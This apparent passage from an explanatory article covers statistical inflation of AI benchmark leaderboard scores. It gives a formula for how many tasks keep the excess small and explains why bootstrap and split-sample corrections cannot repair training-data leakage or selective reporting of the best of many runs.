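When several systems are tied for the lead, the expected excess is δ/√N, where N is the number of tasks and δ depends on the number of tied systems and how closely their errors are related. Xu and colleagues estimate δ from the excess they measured. For SWE-bench Verified, it is 1.12 × √500, or about 25. Rearranging the formula gives the number of tasks needed for a target excess:

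N = (δ / target)²

Because of the square, halving the excess takes four times as many tasks. Limiting the excess to 2 points takes about 160 tasks, and limiting it to a quarter of a point takes about 10,000.

The larger figures are probably too high, because real systems are rarely exactly tied. With 10,000 tasks, the standard error is only about 0.4 points, so a system truly one point better than its rivals would nearly always win, and its score would hardly be inflated. The rule also assumes the set of systems stays the same, so a benchmark needs more tasks if more systems of similar ability join the leaderboard.

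### What no correction can repair

Suppose a system would solve 70 percent of new tasks but scores 79.2 percent because some of the benchmark's tasks were in its training data. The corrections don't remove this error because they all use results from the same leaked tasks. Splitting the benchmark leaves leaked tasks in both halves, and the bootstrap resamples them too. A corrected score of 78.3 percent would still be more than 8 points too high, and a reader might trust it more because it was corrected.

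If a developer tries 60 equally good versions on a 500-task benchmark and publishes only the best score, that score is about 2.7 points too high on average. The bootstrap can estimate this excess from all 60 sets of results. With only the published results, it compares the system with the other leaderboard entries and subtracts almost nothing if none of them is close. Conditioning on having won has the same weakness, because the runner-up may be one of the 59 unpublished versions.

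Fresh tasks can deal with both problems, but only if they stay out of training data and the developer runs the confirming test once or reports every attempt.
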